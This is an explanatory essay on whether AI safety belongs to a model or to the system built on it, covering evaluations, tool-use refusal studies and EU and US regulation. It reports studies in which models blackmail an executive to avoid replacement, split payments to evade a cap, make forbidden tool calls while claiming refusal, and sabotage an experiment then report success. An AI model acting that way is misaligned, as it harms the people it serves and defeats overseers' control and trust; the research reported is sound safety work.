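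Developers' early safety policies applied this reasoning by setting rules for when to retest a model. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a full assessment when a model's performance in risky areas had improved by as much as a fourfold increase in compute would bring, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Testers also had to allow for the scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 set a goal of retesting after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Both companies have since revised their policies.

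One typical enhancement from the 2023 review, with a gain of 5, would exceed Anthropic's fourfold trigger. The six months in those rules is also a long time compared with the 20 days that the first result for GPT-5.6 Sol lasted. That comparison is a little unfair, because an outside organisation ran the test with a generic setup, while a developer knows its own settings and can use them from the start. Even so, a calendar rule works badly for sudden changes. It makes more sense to retest whenever the model gets a new tool, a longer memory, a new permission or another round of training.

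METR has made a claim of this more durable sort. It concluded that further incremental development of models similar to GPT-5 was unlikely to create risks from automated AI research or from AI systems replicating without permission. This conclusion covered a range of future models, so it still applied after the next release. METR later judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk incremental improvement because there were no critical changes to the model's means of acting, architecture or training incentives, and because its time horizon was about 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. Anyone can check a later model against the same list to see whether the earlier conclusion still covers it.

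A claim that a model can't do a task also lasts longer when the model falls far short of it, because a scaffold can only use abilities that the model has. Davidson and colleagues describe a 2023 evaluation of four agent designs on tasks related to copying themselves. The agents could generally find a password in a file system, but none could create a Bitcoin wallet. ARC Prize found something similar when it hired researchers to build scaffolds for three of its public games and then tried them on the rest. One scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with and without it.

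ARC Prize also released a scaffold that scores 100% on every public game by replaying the moves of human players. Any model would get full marks with it, so a high score can be as uninformative about a model as a low one. A scaffold may close a large deficit because its programmers put the solution into it, so that is worth checking first.

A margin protects a claim about only one model at a time. In March 2026, Opus 4.6 was far enough behind on ARC-AGI-3 that a good scaffold could make up the difference in only some games, and a claim about Opus 4.6 with a suitable margin might still hold. The broader claim that leading AI models cannot play such games was out of date within six months, after GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the minimal setup.

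## Does good behaviour in a model test carry over to the system built on the model?

Developers also test what a model tends to do, as distinct from what it can do. They send it harmful requests and count the refusals, or put it in a tempting situation and check whether it lies. Suppose people use the website box to ask the shoe shop's model how to cheat customers out of refunds, and it refuses every time. The owner would like to conclude that the mailbox agent, which runs on the same parameters, won't cheat customers either.

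### Harm that depends on context

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question by looking at the model alone. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails people a link to a malicious website. The email may only mention a deadline and ask the reader to click, as many honest emails do. The harm is in the website, which the model is never shown. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all, so they prefer email scanners and lists of blocked sites. They recommend placing most defences against misuse outside the model.

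The essay, published in March 2024, is mainly about misuse by people. Narayanan and Kapoor think the argument applies less strongly to accidents and other failures. They also accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful whatever anyone does with them, and they don't consider safety training useless.

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (May 2024), Cullen O'Keefe replied that it sometimes makes sense to put a safety measure in the model and sometimes in the system or its setting. He finds blanket statements that rule out either unhelpful.

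Both sides see a use for measures at each level, but they disagree about the default. For misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor presume that defences belong outside the model and then allow exceptions, while O'Keefe wants to choose the place for each risk separately. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay focuses on whether anyone can establish that a model is safe without knowing its use, and O'Keefe's reply focuses on whether changing a model can reduce harm. A factory can improve a car's brakes without knowing who will drive it, though it can't promise that the driver will be safe.

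A correction to the original essay favours O'Keefe's approach. Narayanan and Kapoor had listed sexual images made without consent as an exception, until a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person shown consented. They still think it's worthwhile for developers to make models refuse all nudes, which is much easier to justify than refusing all emails. A model's lack of context therefore doesn't rule out building a defence into it, and the decision also depends on how much refusals would harm innocent users.

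A system can also supply context that its model lacks. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes checking users' identity or institutional affiliation, because people can easily fake context that software infers from the request alone. The shop's mailbox agent can look up whether a customer bought the shoes, so it can catch a false claim that the same model in the website box couldn't check.

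### The same requests with tools

Missing context can't explain why a model refuses an openly harmful request in conversation but acts on it when it has tools. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, tested eight models whose parameters anyone can download. They used the public requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs harmful tasks with software tools for carrying them out, and moved from chat to agent in stages. These are the refusal rates for five of the models:

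| Model | Chat | Agent instructions, no tools | Tools visible, told to answer in words | Told to act with the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

Telling a model to behave as an agent made little difference on its own. Refusals fell once the prompt described the tools, and fell further when it told the model to use them. From the first column to the last, refusal rates fell by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points across the eight models. These two columns are not quite comparable, because another model judged the chat answers, while the researchers judged the tool runs by checking whether the model had called the harmful function. The prompt in the last column also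 explicitly pushed the model to act.

Rodríguez and colleagues could detect the harmfulness of a request from the models' internal activity whether or not the models had tools. With tools, however, that signal had to be considerably stronger before a model refused.

The gap is less consistent in commercial models. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, each alone and inside five scaffolds for scientific work. They sent each request three times and counted it as failed if any answer gave harmful help. GPT-5.2 failed on 2% of the requests alone, 20% inside the scaffold ChemToolAgent and 72% inside DrugAgent. A third scaffold, STELLA, made no difference.

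With plain requests, DrugAgent added 70 percentage points to the failure rate of GPT-5.2, 46 to that of GPT-5.5, 18 to that of GPT-5.6-Luna and nothing to that of GPT-6-Luna. Under an automated attack that kept rewording the requests, however, GPT-6-Luna's failure rate was 2% alone and between 8% and 30% inside the scaffolds. Testing GPT-6-Luna only with plain requests would therefore have wrongly suggested that its good behaviour carries over. Lee and colleagues do not yet know which parts of a scaffold are responsible.

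*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) reports a test closer to the shop's work, with 1,500 runs on two older open models. The models handled bank transfers under a rule that capped each transfer at $1,000 and banned splitting a payment to get round the cap. In one example, a model answered in chat that it could not transfer $2,000 because of the limit, but when given a transfer tool, it made two transfers of $1,000. Llama 3.1 70B never gave rule-breaking advice in chat, but with tools it broke the rule, or tried to, in 63% of ordinary requests.

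The chat version's record was clean partly because it could not move money. Simple controls can also be inadequate. If the shop's code capped each refund at 100 euros, it would stop a refund of 160 euros but not two refunds of 80.

As with the shop's refunds, testers need to check what an agent did as well as what it wrote, or they can miss such behaviour. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six leading models tools for fields such as medicine, finance and law, and collected 17,420 usable runs. In some runs, the model refused the request in its final message although it had already made the forbidden call. They counted 219 such runs even among those where the prompt told the model to check that each action was authorised.

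A low rate of harmful actions can also mislead. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 384 harmful requests each, first in chat and then with tools. Depending on the model, between 10% and 52% of the requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call. The researchers had reworded the second version to name the tools, so the wording may explain part of the gap. Command R 7B had the lowest rate, mainly because it seldom acted. It used a tool on only 11% of all the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

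The scaffold can also improve behaviour. In the same study, adding a safety reminder to the system prompt cut the rate for Gemma 3 27B from 25% to 3%, but the rate for Qwen3 14B fell only from 63% to 39%. Some developers now test models as agents before release. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes low rates of harmful compliance in simulated tasks. In some of these tasks, the model takes over a half-finished job whose next step would do harm.

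### Blackmail in a simulated office

In all these tests, someone asks the model to do something it should not do. In June 2025, Anthropic published experiments on what it calls agentic misalignment, in which a model chooses a harmful action that nobody requested. Anthropic gave each of 16 models the role of an email assistant at a fictional company, with access to company emails and permission to send messages without approval. In the main version, the prompt told the assistant to serve American interests. The emails showed that the company was abandoning this aim, that an executive planned to replace the assistant later that day, and that he was having an affair.

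Many models threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the replacement. Anthropic ran each version 100 times per model and also removed the possible motives:

| Model | Conflicting goal and threat of replacement | Threat of replacement only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 0% |
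| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0% | about 0% | 0% |

In the last column the assistant still had compromising information and a way to send threats, but it had no reason to use them. An ordinary chat test would have missed the behaviour because it would have included neither the emails nor a way to act on them. The middle column counts against the view that goals come only from the prompt, because the prompt there gave the assistant no goal. Anthropic could not tell how far those results came from a drive for self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests or suspicion of the setup.

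The setting was artificial. Anthropic invented the company and, in the main runs, pasted the emails into the prompt as text. Its researchers had repeatedly rewritten the scenario to make misbehaviour more likely in two Claude models. They made honest alternatives look hopeless and mentioned the affair so close to the replacement plan that the text strongly suggested blackmail. The 96% rate therefore applies to one engineered scenario and does not estimate how often office assistants blackmail people. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time.

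Some models may also have taken the scenario for a test. When instructed to consider whether it was one, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was being tested. The rate in a realistic setting could therefore be higher or lower than in the experiment.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) attributes the behaviour largely to a gap in training. The vast majority of the safety examples used to train Claude 4 were chats without tools. Such examples had been enough for models that people mostly talked to, but they did not prepare Claude 4 to act as an agent.

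Anthropic's remedy was more training, some of it still in the form of chat. It wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. Training on these conversations reduced misbehaviour in the agent tests as much as training on the best examples designed to resemble those tests, with about a twenty-eighth as much text. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. This is good evidence for O'Keefe's side, because changing the model improved its behaviour as an agent.

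But a perfect score on one scenario is weak evidence of how a model will behave in another. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 newer models as the assistant at a simulated AI company that had overruled the assistant's objections to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11. In one run, it replaced the approved data with zeros, so that the experiment did nothing, and then reported success. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered in 13 of 20 runs but told the team each time. The researchers were searching for failures and had tailored the scenario to some of the models, so these figures do not rank the models. They also cite a case from outside the laboratory, MJ Rathbun's attack on the matplotlib volunteer, as a warning sign.

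Real use also reveals failures that did not appear in any simulation. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff trying out a model trained for long tasks saw failures that the company's existing tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access. The chance of rare misbehaviour grows with the length of a run, as it does for ordinary errors. If a model takes an unwanted action once in 1,000 steps on average, and the steps are independent, the chance of that action occurring in a run of 500 steps is about 39%.

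### A capable model with two possible answers

A system can also be safer than its model. *AI Safety Is a Category Error* describes a product that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". The product cannot write a threatening email, however capable its model is, because an engineer restricted its output. Poor behaviour by the model in a chat test would therefore be no reason to withdraw the product.

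That reassurance covers only that one product. Anyone who connects the same model to an email account has to assess the new system separately. The consequences of each answer also matter. If the shop's model could output only "refund due" or "no refund due", and software automatically paid the customer when it output "refund due", a wrong "refund due" would still cost the shop money.

Software can also combine narrow answers into a much wider choice. If it asks a model 20 yes-or-no questions and uses the answers to choose a plan, the model can select from 2^20 plans, or about a million. Anyone who claims that a narrow output makes a system safe should therefore state how many answers the software combines and what it does with them.

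### Before and after the context of use is known

Safety engineers dealt with similar problems long before language models. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, use "upstream" for a developer's assessment of a general-purpose model and "downstream" for the assessment of a product where people will use it. A humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on how hard it touches frail residents. In a factory, the same robot mainly endangers maintenance workers, who need to disable its autonomy before they start work. Testing the robot before anyone knows where it will be used cannot show which protection matters more.

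Engineers sometimes assess a part before they know which system it will go into, and the car industry calls this a "safety element out of context". One of the three researchers advised on an electric motor that a manufacturer might fit to each front wheel, to the rear wheels or to the rear axle. Analysing all the possible arrangements was harder than analysing one actual design. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor, so a developer has little hope of covering them all.

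McDermid and colleagues still see value in upstream tests. They want developers to pass on what they learn about how a model fails, so that the people who build on it can work out what harm each failure could cause in their setting. One established method, the hazard and operability study, uses a short list of words to prompt engineers to think of things that could go wrong. Applied to the shop's refunds, it might look like this:

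| Prompt word | What could go wrong | A control outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | A customer who is owed a refund gets nothing | Staff review rejected claims |
| Commission | The agent pays someone who is owed nothing | Code checks the order and its date before paying |
| Too much | The agent splits a large refund to get under the cap | Code caps the total for each order |
| Other than | The money goes to the wrong person | Code pays only the card used for the order |

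Several controls are much better than one only if they don't all fail together. McDermid and colleagues warn that two models trained on the same data are likely to share weaknesses. If the shop used a second copy of its model to approve refunds, an email that fooled the agent might well fool the approver too.

Engineers may aim for no more than one unsafe failure in a million operations, while in some tests, attacks on language models succeed in tens of percent of attempts. Whether that success rate is acceptable depends on what the system does with the model's output, which tests of the model alone largely leave out.

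McDermid and colleagues propose combining both kinds of evidence in one safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. It would have separate parts for the general-purpose model, any model trained for a specific purpose, the wider system and ethical questions such as fairness. The shop could report its model's refusal rate in chat in the part on the general-purpose model, but in the part on the wider system it would still have to show what happens to the customer's money when the model does not refuse.

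## How do laws divide the model from the system, and where do agents fall?

McDermid and colleagues propose a safety case that would combine evidence about the model and the wider system in one document. European Union law separates the two and often makes different companies responsible for them. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), which entered into force on 1 August 2024, imposes one set of duties on providers of AI systems and another on providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. It has no separate rules for agents.

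The level at which a regulator acts limits what it can fix. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT because of how OpenAI had gathered and processed personal data to train its model. The authority let the service return after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that the data may have remained in the model, which the disclosures did not change.

### What turns a model into a system

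Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as content, recommendations or decisions, that "can influence physical or virtual environments". Such a system has some level of autonomy and explicit or implicit objectives, and it may or may not adapt after deployment.

The shoe shop's website box meets this definition because a paragraph of advice can influence whether a customer returns her shoes. The mailbox agent meets it too. The loop distinguished the two under the working definition of an agent, but it doesn't affect whether they meet this one.

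Article 3(63) defines a GPAI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many systems. The Act doesn't define an AI model in general. It therefore imposes no model-level duties for a small model that only spots forged receipts, and covers that model only as part of a system.

*Recital 97*, one of the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law, separates models from systems. Under it, models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems. Putting a model's parameter file behind a chat window therefore makes it a system, even without memory, tools or a scaffold.

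The test is less clear for models that companies sell online. The recital lists an application programming interface (API) among the ways of putting a model on the market, although an API is also an interface. The drafters presumably meant an interface for people. But a developer can run tools, memory and filters on its own servers behind an API, so what it sells as a model may already be a system by the recital's test.

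Article 3(66) adds a mixed category, the GPAI system, which is a system built on a GPAI model that can serve many purposes. The shop example shows how the categories fit together:

| Item | Category under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| The language model that the shop calls through an API | GPAI model |
| A chat assistant that people can use for almost anything | GPAI system |
| The shop's website box | AI system |
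| The shop's mailbox agent | AI system |
| A version of the agent that also judges customers' creditworthiness | High-risk AI system |
| Scaffold code that somebody publishes without a model | Unclear, since it infers nothing by itself |
| The payment company's refund service | None, unless it contains AI of its own |

### A definition that began with agents

Most definitions of AI systems in laws and standards go back to a few sources. Sun and colleagues single out Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* and the OECD's 2019 *Scoping the OECD AI Principles*.

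Russell and Norvig build their account of AI around the intelligent agent, which perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. The OECD's experts adapted this account to describe a generic AI system, which they also called an "intelligent agent". It has sensors that collect data, operational logic that determines what to do, and actuators that change the environment.

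The OECD's short definition included less of the loop between a system and its environment. It described a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing its environment, for objectives that humans define. In 2023 the OECD replaced the human-defined objectives with explicit or implicit ones, and the EU adopted most of the new wording. The new wording can also cover a goal that a system picks up in training without anyone having written it down.

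In this tradition, "AI system" and "agent" began as two names for nearly the same thing. The legal term then widened to include programs that only recommend or predict, and lawmakers never added a second term for programs that act in a loop. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that the rules for GPAI models entered the Act late in the negotiations, when the scheme for systems already existed.

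Article 3's definition of a system excludes a model on its own, however agentic it is, and includes a finished product even if it only answers questions. A company therefore gains nothing under Article 3 by arguing that its product is not an agent.

### The Commission's answer on agents

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its help desk for companies, loosely describes agents as able to receive and process input from their environment and then execute actions that may affect it, for example by calling a function. The Commission acknowledges that people use the term for different things and that the distinction between agents and other AI is still changing.

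An agent typically contains a GPAI model, and it usually counts as a system because it has an interface. The Commission concludes that agents are not a separate category and that the existing definitions cover them. The rules for models and the rules for systems then both apply. The rules for systems include bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, and the Commission adds that a builder may need to design safeguards into the agent to comply.

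Agency can still matter in deciding whether a model poses "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can also designate a model as posing it after weighing the criteria in Annex XIII. Point (e) of that annex covers the model's level of autonomy and the tools it has access to, and the Commission writes that such factors can be decisive.

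Tools are an odd thing for the annex to count when judging a model. They are not part of the model under the definition that Sun and colleagues propose, and the same parameters may have a web browser in one product and no tools in another. The annex makes sense if it refers to tools that a developer supplies with the model or trains it to use, but it is harder to apply to tools that customers add later.

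The Commission's preliminary view of agents confirms that the Act covers them, which few people seriously doubted. It does less to show whether duties written for other kinds of AI deal with what an agent can do. Tracing how the rules apply to one agent is a better way to find out.

### Who owes what for a refund

Suppose the shop buys its mailbox agent from a software company, which built it on an AI developer's model. The developer is the model provider, the software company is the system provider, and the shop is the deployer, the Act's term for whoever uses a system under their own authority. If the shop's own programmers had built the agent, the shop would be both system provider and deployer.

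In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the strictest duties, those for high-risk systems, because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The third column of the table assumes that the software company also sells the agent for judging which customers may pay in instalments.

| Company | If the agent only handles refunds | If it also judges customers' credit, from 2 December 2027 |
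|---|---|---|
| AI developer (model provider) | Since August 2025 for new models: technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. For models with systemic risk, also risk assessment, security and incident reports | The same |
| Software company (system provider) | Since 2 August 2026: make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI, and mark generated text in a form that machines can read | Also risk management, accuracy and robustness, a design that people can oversee, and registration in an EU database |
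| Shoe shop (deployer) | Take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI | Also follow the instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the agent, and monitor it |
| Payment company | Nothing under the Act for supplying the refund tool | An agreement with the software company on sharing information |

According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule. High-risk systems that are products or safety parts of products, such as some medical devices, have until 2 August 2028.

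Nothing in the second column limits how much money the agent can pay out or requires a clerk to approve a large refund. The strict duties depend on use, and refunds are not among the uses in Annex III, a closed list that covers areas such as policing, hiring and credit. A model that answers one question about a loan applicant and then stops can be part of a high-risk system, while an agent with the password to a shop's payment account is not high-risk. The Act ranks systems by the harm a use could do to people's health, safety or rights, not by what an agent can do. This ranking is defensible, and it places a shop's loss of its own money low on the scale.

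The third column also shows how duties can move between companies. Suppose the software company sells the agent only for refunds, and the shop rewrites a few sentences of the prompt so that the agent also decides who may pay in instalments. The shop has changed neither the model nor the code, but the new purpose makes the agent a high-risk system, and the shop becomes its provider, with all the duties in the software company's row.

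According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the amended Article 25(2) then requires the software company, as the original provider, to share documentation, known limitations and ways the system fails, and to give access for testing. These duties lapse if the company "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system for a high-risk use. A careful company will presumably put that in every contract, and the shop would then have to prove the safety of an agent whose inner workings it can't see.

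A company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the new duties apply can keep selling the same type without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. This exemption suits a medical scanner better than an agent whose builder replaces the model every few months. The European Union does not say in its recital on this grace period whether a new model, tool or memory counts as a significant design change.

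The boundary also determines who enforces the rules. The Commission's AI Office supervises GPAI models, and national authorities supervise most systems. Since the Omnibus, the AI Office also supervises most systems built by the same corporate group as the model they use. The AI Office alone would usually supervise an agent that OpenAI builds on its own model. A national authority supervises the shop's agent, while the AI Office supervises the model inside it. If the agent pays the wrong people, each authority may need information that the other holds.

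The AI Office's powers over models are recent. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how providers must give access to a model for evaluation and how the Commission handles cases that may lead to a fine.

### A third of the original compute

Someone who modifies a GPAI model can become the provider of a new one. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set a rough threshold for when this happens, at more than about a third of the compute used to train the original model. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

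Suppose a model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train. The threshold for a modification is 10^25 operations. Fine-tuning that used 1% of the original compute would take 3 × 10^23 operations, about 3% of the threshold. A scaffold requires no training, so its author never reaches the threshold, whatever the scaffold enables the model to do.

None of the five examples from Davidson and colleagues' review would reach the threshold either. The one that used the most compute, a round of fine-tuning, took about 10% of the original compute and greatly improved the model's maths. The threshold measures how much compute a change uses, which is a poor guide to how much capability the change adds.

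A high threshold makes sense, though, because a shop that trains an adapter on its old emails shouldn't have to write the documentation of a leading AI developer. The author of a scaffold may also have duties as a system provider, but only a model provider has to assess systemic risks, such as people losing control of an AI. If an outsider writes a scaffold that makes a model much more capable, the model's provider, not the outsider, was required to foresee it.

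The Act can leave few duties in place, as the case of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a software volunteer in February 2026, shows. Its operator ran OpenClaw, which is open-source, and switched between several companies' models, so no model provider could see everything the agent did. The Act exempts free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk or fall under the bans or the transparency rules. It also exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. If the operator's "social experiment" counts as personal, the operator probably had no duties as a deployer.

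### What a statement of purpose can achieve

Under the Act, whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the provider defines in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A provider can therefore avoid the high-risk classification by building an agent that does almost anything and forbidding high-risk uses in the terms of service.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment in May, treat high-risk uses as part of a system's purpose if the provider presents the system as useful for nearly everything and does not consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the rest of the marketing suggests otherwise. If the software company advertised "one agent for every back-office job" and released a video of it screening loan applicants,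 the agent would be high-risk even if the terms prohibited credit decisions. It would not be high-risk if all the company's materials described it as an agent for returns and refunds.

A builder might also split the work among modules, with one collecting a customer's payment history, another turning it into a score, and a third drafting the decision, so that each looks like a minor clerical aid. The European Commission's draft guidelines would assess these modules as a single system if their joint output materially influences the decision about a person. The draft explicitly applies this rule to agentic systems whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. The law firm Slaughter and May's *A look at the Annex 1 and 3 EU AI Act guidelines* reads the rule as a way to stop companies from avoiding high-risk classification by "strategic system design". A genuinely separate module keeps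 its exemption as long as it does not feed into the decision.

Under the draft, a provider also cannot take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a person. A system intended for credit decisions is still intended for them if a clerk approves each one. High-risk systems are required to have human oversight, so it would be circular to treat that oversight as a reason a system is not high-risk. The clerk's role can matter only as evidence that the software's task is minor, such as preparing a file for someone else to judge.

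For this question, the Commission draws the boundary around all the modules and leaves out the people. That is sensible when the danger is an unfair loan decision, because a hurried clerk may approve whatever appears on the screen. It would be wrong for predicting how much money the shop might lose, because there the clerk may stop the payment.

The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Classification is difficult even for honest providers. Gardhouse and colleagues cite an expert study of 106 uses of AI in which nearly 40% did not fit clearly into any risk class. They also give the example of an agent that analyses leases. It may need no special treatment in an estate agent's office, but it could come close to a high-risk use if a court relied on it to weigh evidence.

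### Testing a model as part of a system

The Act's separation of models from systems would be dangerous if model providers tested only bare models. The Commission's July 2025 Code of Practice for GPAI models addresses this risk for the most advanced models, but signing it is voluntary. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta has refused.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code applies to providers of models with systemic risk and does not cover AI systems as such. But its signatories accept that they should consider the system architecture, other software around the model and the computing power available while it runs, as far as they can reasonably foresee them.

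Appendix 3.2 turns this into instructions for tests. Signatories must try at least as hard to bring out a model's abilities as people who might misuse it would. They must also match the conditions in which they expect the model to be used, for example with equivalent scaffolding and tools. They should base these conditions on the systems planned for the model and on those that already use similar models. A provider that knows of customer-service agents with access to payments could not test its model only by asking it questions in a chat window.

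The Code also requires a safety margin to account for capabilities the tests may have missed and for improvements made after testing, similar to the buffer Davidson and colleagues recommended. Providers must also repeat lighter tests at points they choose in advance, which can include changes in what the model has access to.

A provider has to match existing systems only if it knows of them, and companies that buy access through an API seldom publish their scaffolds. After release, signatories must monitor the model inside their own products. For other companies' products, the Code suggests methods such as collecting user feedback and watching public forums. Many of its requirements call for whatever is "appropriate" or "state of the art", and the provider is the first to judge what that means.

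The Code's glossary also uses "model" broadly, counting versions with access to different tools, or with different safeguards, as versions of the same model. Under Sun and colleagues' definition, some of these differences belong to the system. The Code's usage suits risk assessment because providers must examine the versions that people will run. It also means that when a provider reports that "the model" passed a test under the Code, "the model" may include a browser and a filter.

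The Code's legal protection is less certain than some accounts suggest. In the Omnibus, the European Union states that following a code of practice does not create a presumption that a provider complies with the Act, although providers can rely on a code that the authorities have found adequate. Gardhouse and colleagues, however, write that following the Code does create this presumption.

### Is the model or the system the right thing to regulate?

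Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act has a deeper problem, its "artifact-centric" approach. They mean that the Act regulates separate technical objects and assumes that someone can assess each object's risks before sale and assign them to a known company. But an agent's risks depend on its surroundings, tools and permissions, which can change every day.

Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine in its office, choosing the stock and setting the prices. The machine lost money because Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked. A later version with better models and tools did well in Anthropic's offices. At the Wall Street Journal, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The model and scaffold were the same at both companies, but different people were making requests.

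Gardhouse and colleagues argue that several of the Act's duties for high-risk systems fit agents badly. Accuracy can only be measured against a correct answer, and an agent that allocates scarce housing aid has to balance aims for which there may be no single correct result. The Act also requires a stop button or similar way to halt a system in a safe state, but halting the shop's agent after it has paid a stranger does not recover the money. Providers have to design for human oversight, yet Gardhouse and colleagues find that deployers, who are closest to what the agent does, have only limited duties to put those designs into practice.

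The clearest gap concerns the companies that supply an agent's tools. The refund service determines what the agent can do with the shop's money, but its supplier is neither a model provider nor a system provider. Even for high-risk systems, the Act relies mainly on contracts between the builder and such suppliers. Gardhouse and colleagues recommend looking to the laws that already govern an agent's surroundings, such as contract law and financial regulation. For example, a payment company has to follow payment rules whether a person or a program makes the request.

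The criticism is strongest on permissions. Replacing a dummy payment password with a live one changes neither the model nor the agent's stated purpose, so it need not trigger any new duty, even though it makes losses possible. The label "artifact-centric" is less fair to the rest of the Act. High-risk status depends on the use, the draft guidelines call for linked modules to be assessed together, and the Code requires tests with tools. Gardhouse and colleagues are also predicting how rules that do not apply until December 2027 will work, so no cases yet show whether they are right.

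Much depends on the people who enforce the rules. In late 2025, the AI Office had about 125 staff for all its tasks. METR employs 30 people who mostly study the risks of agents built on leading models.

### Laws with a different trigger

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, places its duties on developers. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a safety framework and report on each new model above the threshold. Gardhouse and colleagues interpret this law and New York's similar RAISE Act as a shift from regulating the artifact to regulating the developer. They warn that both laws may miss highly capable agents from smaller companies.

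The shift is only partial, because the California law still uses the compute behind a model to decide which developers it covers. That measure is becoming less useful. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic remains a covered developer if it has trained even one model above the threshold, but the law would not require a report on a leading model below it. Whether a model crosses the threshold could depend on how a company adds up its compute, since California also counts later fine-tuning.

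The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall outside California's definition but above the EU's threshold. The EU's presumption probably still covers most leading models, and the Commission can designate smaller ones under Annex XIII. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter worried that the threshold would cover too many models. They had assumed that the duties on systemic risk would apply to between 5 and 15 providers, and they warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 operations within a few years.

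Better training methods will eventually weaken any fixed compute threshold. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability to a sixth every year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 1.7 × 10^25 next year and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after, which is below both thresholds. Scaffolds weaken the thresholds further, because they add ability without adding to the operations counted.

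One response is to base regulation on the company rather than the model, as Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). A law could identify the companies it covers by their spending on AI research, for example. A regulator could then examine how a company tests, secures and uses all its AI, including models it never sells. The company would have less reason to argue about where a model ends. But a rule for large developers would not cover the software company that built the shop's agent, or the person who ran MJ Rathbun.

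The US government has also acted against particular models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, as Lawfare reported in October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Withdrawing a model stops everything that depends on it at once, including agents the model's developer has never heard of and harmless chat boxes on websites.

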